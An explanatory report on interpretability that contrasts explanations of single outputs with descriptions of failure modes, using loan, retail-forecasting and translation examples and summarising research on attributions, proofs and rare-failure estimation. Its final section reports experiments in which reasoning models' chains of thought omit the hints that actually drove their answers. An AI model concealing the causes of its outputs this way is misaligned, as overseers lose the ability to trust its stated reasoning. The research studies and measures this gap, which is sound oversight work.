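# Understanding where AI models fail versus explaining their individual outputs

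## Two kinds of knowledge about a model

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to make AI models understandable to people. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design a model's training process, not the abilities that result. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. Interpretability is needed because nobody can simply read off from those numbers what rules the model now follows. Lenders and hospitals still use such models, so somebody has to decide whether to accept an output, or whether to release, restrict or correct a system. Making these decisions is called *oversight*, whether a loan officer or a regulator does it.

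People who oversee a model can ask why it produced a particular output, and where, how often and why it goes wrong. An *output explanation* is an account of why a model gave one output for one input. A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. A description of a failure mode includes the conditions under which it happens and, if known, its rate and cause.

Two early papers supplied much of the vocabulary. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He separated transparency, or understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, an account that the model or a separate method produces after the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, added the distinction between local and global interpretability.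 Both papers briefly discuss failures. Lipton remarks that trusting a model may mean caring about which examples it gets right, as well as how often it is right.

### A lender's model

An imaginary lender uses a model to decide 10,000 loan applications in a year. Auditors later check every decision against the lender's rules and find 500 errors, where the model refused people who qualified or approved people who did not. The model is therefore 95% accurate. The auditors then split the decisions by type of employment.

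| Applicants | Decisions | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-employed | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 340 | 3.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The self-employed make up 4% of the applicants but account for 32% of the errors. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) describe a medical version of the same problem in *Towards Accountable AI*. A diagnostic system with 95% accuracy can be highly unreliable for an under-represented group of patients if most of its errors fall on them.

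Now suppose the model refuses a self-employed translator, and the lender correctly tells her that her income and length of employment counted most against her. This explanation doesn't show that the model is wrong about 40% of self-employed applicants. A second lender's model might be wrong about only 3% of them and still refuse her for the same two reasons, in which case she would get the same explanation. Even many such explanations would not by themselves reveal the error rate, because it depends on which decisions were right, and the explanations only describe how the model reached them.

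The 40% error rate also doesn't give the translator a reason for her refusal. The model decided 240 of the 400 self-employed applications correctly, and hers may be one of them. She can't even work out from the figure how likely it is that her refusal was a mistake, because it counts wrong refusals and wrong approvals together. Suppose the model refused 200 of the 400 applications. If 150 of the 160 errors were refusals, three in four refusals were mistaken, but if only 10 were, one in twenty was.

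Knowing the cause of a failure mode helps explain individual outputs, but it doesn't establish that the same cause produced a particular one. Perhaps the application form asks for months with the current employer, self-employed people leave the box empty, and the model treats an empty box as zero. That would explain many of the 160 errors, but it might not explain the translator's refusal, since her income could have been too low anyway. To find out, someone would have to fill in the box and run her application again.

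### Words for explaining an output

That rerun uses a *counterfactual input*, a version of the original input changed to test whether the output changes too. Much of the work on output explanations relies on some form of this method.

A *feature attribution* is a post-hoc explanation that scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. The translator's might be income −0.6, length of employment −0.3 and years at current address +0.1, where negative scores count against approval. For images, the usual form is a saliency map, which highlights the regions where a change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that such a map holds only locally, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one.

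Language models offer explanations in words. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, such as a few lines comparing the translator's income with the monthly repayments before a refusal. A *self-explanation* is a model's own account of why it answered as it did, which the lender would get by asking the model afterwards to justify the refusal. Sharkey and colleagues observe that reading a chain of thought counts as interpretability in the sense that it aims to explain a decision, but that it makes no direct use of the model's internals.

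Any of these accounts can sound right and be wrong. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Suppose a model refuses a loan at any income but approves it when the lender changes the postcode. An explanation that cites income would be unfaithful. Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained on human players' comments, explains the strategy. The explanation may be plausible without describing what drove the moves. Faithfulness is hard to check because the true causes are rarely known. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output.

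*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, and researchers usually measure it with and without an explanation. If a loan officer guesses the model's decision correctly on 70 of 100 applications unaided, and on 85 after reading explanations, the explanations added 15 points. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this exercise forward simulation, and they specify that the person must predict the model's output regardless of the true one. So an officer could predict every decision perfectly, the 500 wrong ones included, and have no idea which ones were wrong. (Lipton uses the word "simulatability" differently, for a model so simple that a person could work through all its calculations in reasonable time.)

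### Words for looking inside

*Mechanistic interpretability* explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. When a network processes an application, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces a decision. Researchers have several tools for studying these intermediate steps.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from these activations. If a probe can tell from the activations alone which applicants are self-employed, that information is present inside the model. The model may not use it, so Sharkey and colleagues treat probes as a source of hypotheses that need further tests.

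Those tests are interventions. *Ablation* means removing or replacing an internal component to see what depends on it. The lender's engineers might blank out one component and check whether decisions about the self-employed change while the others stay the same. *Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this vector as a small mathematical offset. The engineers might add the offset associated with self-employment to the model's activations for a salaried applicant and see whether an approval becomes a refusal. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such interventions test whether an internal part is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour *on a specified distribution*, that is, for a stated population of inputs.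 This condition matters for oversight because a component that has no effect on decisions about salaried applicants may strongly affect decisions about others.

A *circuit* is a small part of a network said to carry out a particular task, such as the few components that compare income with repayments. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits more technically as sparse subgraphs of the model's computational graph. Circuits are harder to find because a neuron, the smallest unit of the network, often stands for more than one thing. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to split the first one's activations into many components, few of them active at once.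 It takes in a list of N activations, passes it through a hidden layer of more than N units, and has to rebuild the original list while most of those units stay at or near zero. If this works, one hidden unit might respond to mentions of freelance work and to little else.

### Words for describing failures

A *slice* is a describable group of inputs on which someone measures performance separately, such as the lender's applications from self-employed people or an image classifier's night-time photographs. A *behaviour description* tells users how a system performs on a given slice. An example is a note on the loan officer's screen that the model gets four in ten self-employed applicants wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) introduced the term in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* and tested such notes on people. They distinguish behaviour descriptions from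 explanations much as this report distinguishes failure modes from output explanations. They write that explainable AI attempts to describe why a system produced a certain output, while behaviour descriptions cover what patterns of output it tends to produce.

A *failure taxonomy* is a set of defined categories for sorting observed failures. The lender's might include "empty field treated as zero", "joint income counted once" and "foreign currency not converted". Because a slice groups inputs rather than errors, the 160 errors in the self-employed slice could be spread across all three categories. Nushi and colleagues separate *when* a system fails from *how* it fails. A face recogniser might make more mistakes on old men wearing eyeglasses, which is a pattern in its inputs. It might also fail whenever its face-detecting component has low confidence, which relates failures to the system's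 parts. A good description of a failure mode would include both kinds of information.

Failure rates go out of date when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. This difference is called *distribution shift*, and using the model can itself cause it. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, asthma patients would lose the care that had kept them alive, and the prediction would no longer hold.

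Researchers rarely know all of a model's real faults, so they sometimes add one on purpose, called a *planted fault*, and check investigators' findings against it. For example, they might train the lender's model to refuse everyone from one postcode, then ask a team that doesn't know this to find out what is wrong with the model.

### Local and global interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim define local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. They define global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general, which they think may matter for scientific understanding or for detecting bias. Sharkey and colleagues find a similar split in the history of the field, between asking why a model made a particular decision and asking how it solved a general class of problems.

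The distinction between output explanations and failure modes only partly matches the one between local and global knowledge of a model. An output explanation is local by definition, and a failure mode always concerns more than one input. But "global" describes how much of the model's behaviour an account covers, and an account can cover all of it without describing any errors.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation of a model *f* as a second, simpler model *T* whose outputs stay close to those of *f*. A local explanation has to do this for all inputs within some distance *r* of the case in question, and a global one for the whole region of inputs that matters for the task. Both are judged by how much *T* disagrees with *f*. The error rate on a slice is instead the share of inputs *x* in the slice for which *f*(*x*) differs from the correct answer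 *y*(*x*). Because the definition of an explanation doesn't include *y*, a perfect global summary of the lender's model would reproduce all 500 errors without marking any of them as errors.

An imperfect summary can be worse. Suppose the lender summarizes its model in a page of rules that agree with the model on 96% of applications. The other 4% could be exactly those from the 400 self-employed applicants.

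A correct local explanation does not necessarily hold globally. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) uses the example of a loan decision. One applicant's income may determine the decision, so that anyone with the same income would probably get the same result whatever their age. Across the whole model, income may determine much less, because other applicants' outcomes depend on how several features interact.

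Sometimes, though, a single local explanation does expose a failure. Suppose the explanation of the translator's result lists "length of employment: 0 months", and the officer knows that the translator has been self-employed for eleven years. The officer can see the fault immediately by comparing the explanation with what they already know. They can also guess that it affects other self-employed people, but would have to count cases to find out how often it occurs.

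A local explanation may reveal a fault that counting errors would miss. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system translating an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish, where the grammar forces a choice of gender. An accuracy test would pass the masculine form because it is a valid translation. But finding out what caused the choice could reveal a bias that no single output shows, such as the model choosing the masculine because the person was a doctor.

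### Four oversight tasks

In *Interpretability techniques*, a guide from the Assuring Autonomy programme, Ward advises anyone who wants an interpretable system to ask who needs to understand it, what they need to understand and when. These needs differ considerably. A table in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists high-level rationales for end users, explanations of a system's errors for the engineers who deploy it, and system-level summaries for auditors. Sorting these needs by the decision at stake, rather than by audience, gives four tasks.

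*Judging one output.* The loan officer must accept or override the translator's refusal. An output explanation might help if it contains something the officer can check. The 40% might also help, as a warning to look more closely. Cabrera and colleagues describe people making such decisions as relying on a mental model of when the system tends to be right, which is knowledge of failure modes even when nobody has written it down.

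*Giving reasons to the person affected.* The translator wants to know why the lender refused her and perhaps what she could change. Some laws give people like her a right to an explanation. Orgad and colleagues mention research that judges explanations by whether they help a person get a different outcome next time, for instance by raising their income. An error rate doesn't explain her refusal or show her what to change, though it might be useful if she contests the decision.

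Deciding whether and where a system may be used requires looking at groups of applicants rather than a single one. The lender's board could let the model decide the 9,600 other applications and send the 400 self-employed ones to staff, which would leave the model with an error rate of 3.5%. To make that choice, the board needs to know the error rate for each group and have some idea of what the auditors have missed. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail, and they offer this as a reason for wanting interpretability.

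An investigator usually starts from one bad decision, or a handful, and needs to know what caused it and how many other decisions share the cause. Ward distinguishes understanding a harmful decision after the fact from predicting and preventing future ones, and an investigation tends to need both. Lee and colleagues point out that benchmarks may show when a model fails without explaining why or how to fix it. In the lender's case, an explanation of the translator's refusal could lead the investigator to the empty box on the form. To find out how many people the lender owes a new decision, the investigator would have to rerun the other 399 self-employed applications with the box filled in.

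## What theory says one explanation can reveal about other outputs

The investigator in the lender's case had to rerun 399 applications because the explanation of one refusal did not show what had happened in the others. How much one explanation can reveal about other outputs depends on which inputs were used to compute it. The formulas for LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature-attribution methods, show this clearly.

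### How LIME and SHAP score a feature

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, finds a simple model that gives nearly the same outputs as the real one close to a chosen input:

ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

Here *x* is the input, such as the translator's application, and *f* is the lender's model. *G* is a family of simple models, usually linear, that includes *g*. The weight πₓ(*z*) is large when an altered application *z* is close to *x* and shrinks with distance. *L* measures how badly *g* approximates *f* by adding up the squared differences between *f*(*z*) and *g*(*z*), each multiplied by πₓ(*z*). Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, such as the number of features *g* uses. In practice, a computer generates a hundred or more altered copies of the application, runs each one through *f*, and fits a weighted linear formula to the outputs.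 The coefficients of that formula are the explanation, ξ(*x*).

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and feature *j* gets the score

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* of features that leaves out *j*. The total number of features is *p*, and |*S*| is the number in the group. *v*(*S*) is the average output of *f* when the features in *S* keep the applicant's own values and the others take values from a *baseline*, usually the training data. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in the average output when the applicant's value for *j* joins the group. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come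 before *j*. So φⱼ is the average effect of revealing *j*, over all the orders in which someone could reveal the features.

Suppose the lender's model uses only income and length of employment, and its average score is 0.60. Filling in only the translator's income lowers the average to 0.40, filling in only her length of employment lowers it to 0.45, and filling in both gives her score, 0.10. Revealing income first changes the score by −0.20, and revealing it second changes it by −0.35, so income gets the average of the two, −0.275. Length of employment gets the average of −0.15 and −0.30, which is −0.225. These two values add up to −0.50, the difference between her score and the model's average.

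LIME and SHAP calculate different things, so they can disagree about the same refusal. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can happen even when both explanations are faithful. LIME might rank income first because small changes in income would move the translator's score most, while SHAP might rank length of employment first because the time she has been employed for is far from the average applicant's. LIME also generates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same application may give the features different scores.

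### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose the lender is choosing between two models, and *x*₁ is the loan size in thousands. The models give identical outputs when *x*₁ is at most 100. Above 100, the strict model still checks income, but the lax model approves every application.

A customer asks for a loan of 5,000, so *x*₁ = 5. LIME's altered copies might range from 3 to 7. Both models return the same output for every copy, so LIME fits the same *g* to both and gives the same explanation. The same is true of any method that uses only the models' behaviour near *x*₁ = 5, including one that measures how steeply the output changes there. The explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model's decision about this customer, and the lender would still not learn that the lax model gives large loans to anyone who asks. Widening the neighbourhood past 100 would help, but *g* would then have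 to approximate the model over a much larger range and would usually be less accurate at 5.

SHAP uses more distant inputs, because the baseline includes applicants who want more than 100,000. The lax model approves all of them, which raises its average output and changes its scores at *x*₁ = 5. So the two explanations may well differ, but the lender can't tell from the scores what caused the difference.

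### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, using the explanation of one output to infer how a small change in the input would affect the output can be no better than guessing. For example, a positive score for income may not help a loan officer predict whether a little more income would raise the applicant's chances. The result concerns outputs for nearly the same input, which are the easiest other outputs to ask about.

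The theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores always add up to the model's output at *x* minus its average output over the baseline, as the translator's did. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to *x*.

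The first assumption is that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the small window around *x* that the officer is asking about. One training example outside the window is enough. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the window with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

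Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attribution can reliably tell apart any two different behaviours inside the window, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". The rule's worst-case sensitivity and worst-case specificity add up to at most 1, the total a coin flip achieves.

The proof works by changing the model outside the range of incomes the officer is examining. Suppose the applicant's income is 5 on some scale and the officer examines a window from 4 to 6. Inside the window, a rising model outputs income minus 5 and a falling model outputs 5 minus income, so both output 0 for this applicant. Suppose both models ignore every other feature, so that linearity allows us to consider income alone. If half the baseline applicants are spread evenly around 5 inside the window, each model's average over them is 0.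 The outputs for the other half are still unconstrained, so we can make both models average −2 there. The overall average is then −1 for both, and completeness forces both to give income a score of 0 − (−1) = +1. An outside average of +2 would have given both a score of −1.

Any rule that uses only the score must treat these two models alike. If it returns "falling" with probability *r* when the score is +1, it is right about the falling model with probability *r* and about the rising model with probability 1 − *r*, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

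This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered a very simple family of models, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve. At the input they chose, the sign of the attribution still disagreed with the sign of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For a sample of inputs, they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range, reran the model, and checked whether attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the local slope did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

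The theorems cover only conclusions drawn from one attribution at one input, without further knowledge of the data or the training. They don't show that combining attributions from many inputs must fail, and they don't apply to LIME. If the officer knows that the model is linear, most attribution methods give the right answer. The officer can always change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether small changes in ten features affect the output. The check would give no false alarms and have a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect.

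*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility proof, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also shows that scores for whole groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. That may help someone who can choose the form of explanation, but they still need to know what happens away from *x*.

### A retailer's forecasting errors

Even an explanation that is right about a model may not distinguish the model's mistakes from its successes. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, encountered this problem at Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer, whose analysts wanted to know why a sales forecast had gone badly wrong. The model predicted sales for 563 stores from 45 features, such as advertising costs, floor surface and number of transactions. About 4% of its forecasts had errors large enough to count as outliers.

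Lucic and colleagues used LIME to find the five most important features for each forecast in the test data. Advertising costs filled 18.8% of the top-five places for forecasts with large errors and 18.7% for reasonable forecasts. (The paper's text calls these percentages of forecasts, but they add up to about 95% across all the listed features, so they must be shares of the places.) The same eight features were the most common in both groups, and none of their shares differed by more than 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers showed LIME explanations to test users at the company, the users could not make sense of questions about the errors.

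Like the summaries of the lender's model, LIME's formula doesn't include the correct answer, which here is the actual sales figure. If the model relies on advertising costs for every store, LIME will show that reliance whether the forecast is good or bad.

The researchers' own method does use the actual sales figure. It varies the important features at random, keeps the versions whose forecasts come reasonably close to that figure, and shows the analyst the range of values in those versions. All five important features lay outside this range in 48% of the large errors and 24% of the reasonable forecasts. This is some help in explaining an error afterwards, but it would be a poor way to detect errors. Out of 10,000 forecasts, about 400 would be large errors and 9,600 would be reasonable. All five features would be out of range in 192 of the large errors and about 2,300 of the reasonable forecasts,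 so only one in thirteen of the forecasts flagged this way would be a large error. The method also can't warn of an error in advance, because calculating the range requires the sales figure that the model was supposed to predict.

### What clean tests leave open

Counting errors requires no explanation, but it also has limits. If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level. For large *n*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

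After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The bounds are weaker for subgroups. If self-employed people make up 4% of the 3,000 test applications, the lender has tested only 120 of them, and the failure rate for that group could be as high as 2.5%.

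All this assumes that the model will be used on cases like those in the tests. If none of the 3,000 applications is for more than 100,000, the strict and lax models will get identical results, and 3/*n* will not apply to larger loans. A later section covers methods for extrapolating from small tests to rarer behaviour, but these also require assumptions about untested cases.

Local explanations and tests both depend on running the model on particular inputs. The weights determine what the model does on every input, so two lines of research try to use the weights to learn more about the model than local explanations or tests show.

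### Proofs from a model's weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of a network's internals to prove a guarantee about its errors. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, and this check showed that the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

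The researchers then worked out how the networks do it. Each network has a single attention head, a component that determines how much each number in the sequence contributes to the answer. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight, and the head copies it to the output. The rest of the network has little effect.

A proof can use this account to avoid checking every sequence. For example, if a network answers correctly on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on related sequences that mix those numbers, so the computer needs to check only the simpler ones. The proof assumes the worst possible value for anything the account leaves out. This gives a *lower bound*, an accuracy that the network is certain to reach or exceed.

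| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into parts | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the fuller account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof that uses the network's division into parts needs about four million times less computation than the full check. It shows that at most 4.69% of answers are wrong, with no sampling uncertainty. This improves on an explanation of one output, but the true error rate is almost sixty times lower than this limit, and the proof doesn't show which answers are wrong.

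Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful account of the network gave a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns the best guarantee it can derive. An explanation that sounds good but misses much of the computation would yield a weak guarantee.

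The main obstacle is that small gaps in understanding compound. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified several matrices in one-layer networks, each simplification introduced only a small error. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine, and this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error. Some proofs guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel out.

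A proof also needs an exact definition of a correct answer and of the population of inputs. Both are easy to define when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. But a lender would have to write down which applicants qualify and how often each kind of application arrives.

### Estimating rare failures without sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up certainty and asking what typically happens to the unexplained parts, instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made this its main research programme. It looks for *heuristic explanations*, which are descriptions of a network's structure that an algorithm can use to estimate, without proof, how often the network does something.

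The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding a network could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and someone who understands the network can tell that the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling whole outputs would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

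ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has a reasonably short explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. For networks with a lot of structure, ARC expects the algorithm to do much better. These explanations are not meant for people and might be as large and as hard to read as the network itself, so a loan officer would get a failure rate from them but no reasons.

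ARC's most complete result so far is for random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with weights drawn at random. The algorithm starts with the averages, covariances and higher-order cumulants of the whole population of inputs; the higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. It then uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes these statistics, through to the output, without running the network on any input. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions had a mean squared error roughly 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation.

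The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers used their algorithm to estimate how often a particular value inside the network would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. If none of those samples had exceeded the threshold, the 3/*n* rule would only have put the rate below about 1 in 1,900. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error of under 30%.

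These figures describe average performance over many random networks, so they don't guarantee the estimate for any one of them. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. The larger problem is that a network used to decide loans would be trained, not random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that the method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, whereas training can make more complicated ones important. ARC thinks the algorithm would need extra information about which of these to track, built up step by step as the network trains. ARC also has no general method yet for inputs that are available only as a set of examples, as loan applications are.

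Research on trained language models has so far addressed narrower questions. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) set the task of estimating how often a model's next token, a word or piece of a word, will be one specified token. If the true probability is far below 1/*n*, then *n* samples will almost always contain no examples, so they can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Methods that extrapolated from the model's activations did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Importance sampling searches for inputs likely to produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having done so. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) took up the same task for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with a new method that works on the activations of the final layer.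 Estimating the probability of a single token would be useful, but most failures that worry an overseer, such as a wrongful refusal, can't be recognised from one token.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives a reason for persisting with this research. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they cannot predict that rate from how the model works, so they have little idea which changes to the problems would make it fail. An explanation of why the model succeeds might allow such predictions. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

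### When an interpretation counts as evidence

ARC can judge an explanation by the accuracy of the estimate it produces. Most interpretations of a network are sentences in ordinary language, such as "this neuron responds to doctors", and it's less obvious how to tell whether an overseer should rely on one. Lee and colleagues argued in May 2026 that an interpretation can serve as evaluation only if it meets three standards. It must be *falsifiable*, meaning a test or intervention could prove it wrong. It must be *reproducible*, meaning researchers find the same mechanism again in other runs and after small changes to the input. And it must be *predictive*, meaning it specifies in advance what the model will do in new conditions.

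Their example of a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish shows why the last standard matters. Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the system choose the masculine article *el*. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be responding to "doctor", which would mean that the system infers gender from profession, or to "male", which would be harmless.

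| Person in the sentence | If the neuron responds to "doctor" | If it responds to "male" | In the training data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male doctor | Active | Active | Yes |
| Female nurse | Inactive | Inactive | Yes |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive | No |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active | No |

Both readings are falsifiable. If researchers ablate the neuron and the system still writes *el* for male doctors, that counts against both, but if the masculine article disappears, the result supports both equally. Both are also reproducible, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because repeating the experiment on similar sentences gives the same result. Elsewhere in the paper, they ask that a reproducible interpretation also hold for unfamiliar inputs, which makes that standard overlap with prediction. Only sentences about female doctors and male nurses can distinguish the two readings,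 just as only applications of 100,000 or more could distinguish the strict model from the lax one.

An engineer who suppresses the neuron might reduce the bias if it responds to "doctor", but could make the system mistranslate sentences that explicitly mention a man if it responds to "male". The neuron might also be active for both female doctors and male nurses, in which case neither reading is right.

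Interpreting the neuron helps in deciding which test sentences to write, such as sentences about female doctors. Once somebody has thought of those sentences, reading the translations is enough to measure how often the system gets gender wrong. If the "doctor" interpretation holds up in the new tests, an overseer could also use the neuron to check individual translations for bias.

Some real interpretations fail such tests. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but the feature did not carry over when the same model received ordinary web text. Circuits that miss a model's errors, discussed in a later section, raise a similar problem. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods and found that none currently meets all three standards. For prediction, they rated sparse autoencoders and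 probes "maybe". Attention maps failed, as did concept bottleneck models, which base their outputs on concepts labelled by human experts.

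## Experiments on whether stated reasoning matches its causes

People often take a language model's own chain of thought as the explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did. If researchers control one of the causes of an answer, they can test whether the chain of thought is faithful without looking inside the model.

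### The hint experiment

The usual test adds a cause to the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

1. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases where the answer switches to C, because the hint probably caused the switch.
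4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Researchers usually report the result as a faithfulness rate.

The design comes from Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar cases that differed in some biasing feature, which affected the answers but didn't appear in any of the chains of thought. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) gives as examples a pattern in the positions of the correct answers and an answer attributed to an authority. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases where the reasoning even denied that the question contained a hint, although the hint had influenced the answer.

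### Anthropic's study of two reasoning models

In April 2025, Anthropic ran the experiment on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Anthropic used six types of hint: an expert's opinion, an earlier answer for the model to stay consistent with, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, code that appeared to grade the answer, and information the model had supposedly obtained without authorization. Some hints pointed to the correct answer and others to a wrong one.

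On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and R1's in 39%. For the more worrying hints, such as those involving unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Mentions also seemed rarer on harder questions.

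A classifier based on another Claude Sonnet model scored the mentions. The researchers also corrected for chance, because a model sometimes changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, a reply from an organization that evaluates AI models, explains that Anthropic's correction assumes an equal chance of guessing any answer. Suppose 100 answers to four-option questions switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to one of the two remaining options. The hint didn't cause those 40 switches, which average 20 per option, so about 20 of the switches to the hinted option were probably also due to chance. The hint therefore caused about 80 switches. If 25 chains of thought mention the hint, the corrected rate is 25 out of 80, or 31%.

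METR objects that a model may have ruled out some options before guessing, which makes it more likely to switch to the hinted answer by chance. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included correct hints, a researcher might have counted these 16 cases as unfaithful reasoning.

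To test whether training could make mentions more common, Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, where written reasoning should be more useful. The rate rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

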